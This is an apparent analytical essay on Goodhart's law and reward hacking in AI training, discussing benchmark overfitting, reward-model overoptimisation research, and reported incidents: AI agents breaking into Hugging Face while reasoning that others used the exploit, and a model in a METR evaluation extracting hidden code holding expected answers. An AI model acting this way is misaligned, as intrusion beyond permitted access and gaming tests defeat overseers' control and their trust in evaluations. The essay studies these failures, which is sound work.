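The wider worry about Goodhart's law is that AI systems will optimise imperfect objectives so hard that they do something nobody wanted. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* makes this argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. If the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, such as users' approval or a benchmark score, the model may learn to flatter or cheat. The essay's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

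The essay's explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from that incident. The essay quotes an agent reasoning that the task was impossible, that other agents were using the exploit, and that it should therefore continue. This shows an agent pursuing a goal by forbidden means, but not which rewards it learned this from.

Low overfitting on old benchmarks is only slight evidence against Goodhart's law. The replications mostly concern people choosing among finished models, which is a limited form of optimization. Choosing one model out of a million uses at most about 20 bits of information about the test, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Reinforcement learning with a million pass-or-fail attempts could use up to a million bits, and it uses them to change the model itself. Researchers who adapt their designs over many rounds fall somewhere in between.

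More importantly, a model can exploit a reward without overfitting to any particular task. A coding model that has learned to get incomplete fixes past weak tests can do the same on new tasks. The reassuring replications could not have detected this kind of construct failure.

Selection is not always safe either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, either by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it could fall while the smaller model's score kept rising. Research benchmarks may therefore have held up as much because optimisation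 pressure was limited as because researchers used selection.

Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiment supports this, since their AI agents overfitted mainly when they could see the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. Ben Recht, whose group produced much of the reassuring evidence on image benchmarks, expects people to optimise for the score. In *Benchmarking Culture*, he writes that "once you declare your expectations and metrics, everything becomes optimization".

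Some recent models exploit tests without such instructions. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay on AI benchmarks, describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, in which the model extracted hidden source code that contained expected answers. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The figures show a far larger gap between score and capability than the replications found, though they don't show what in training led the model to cheat.
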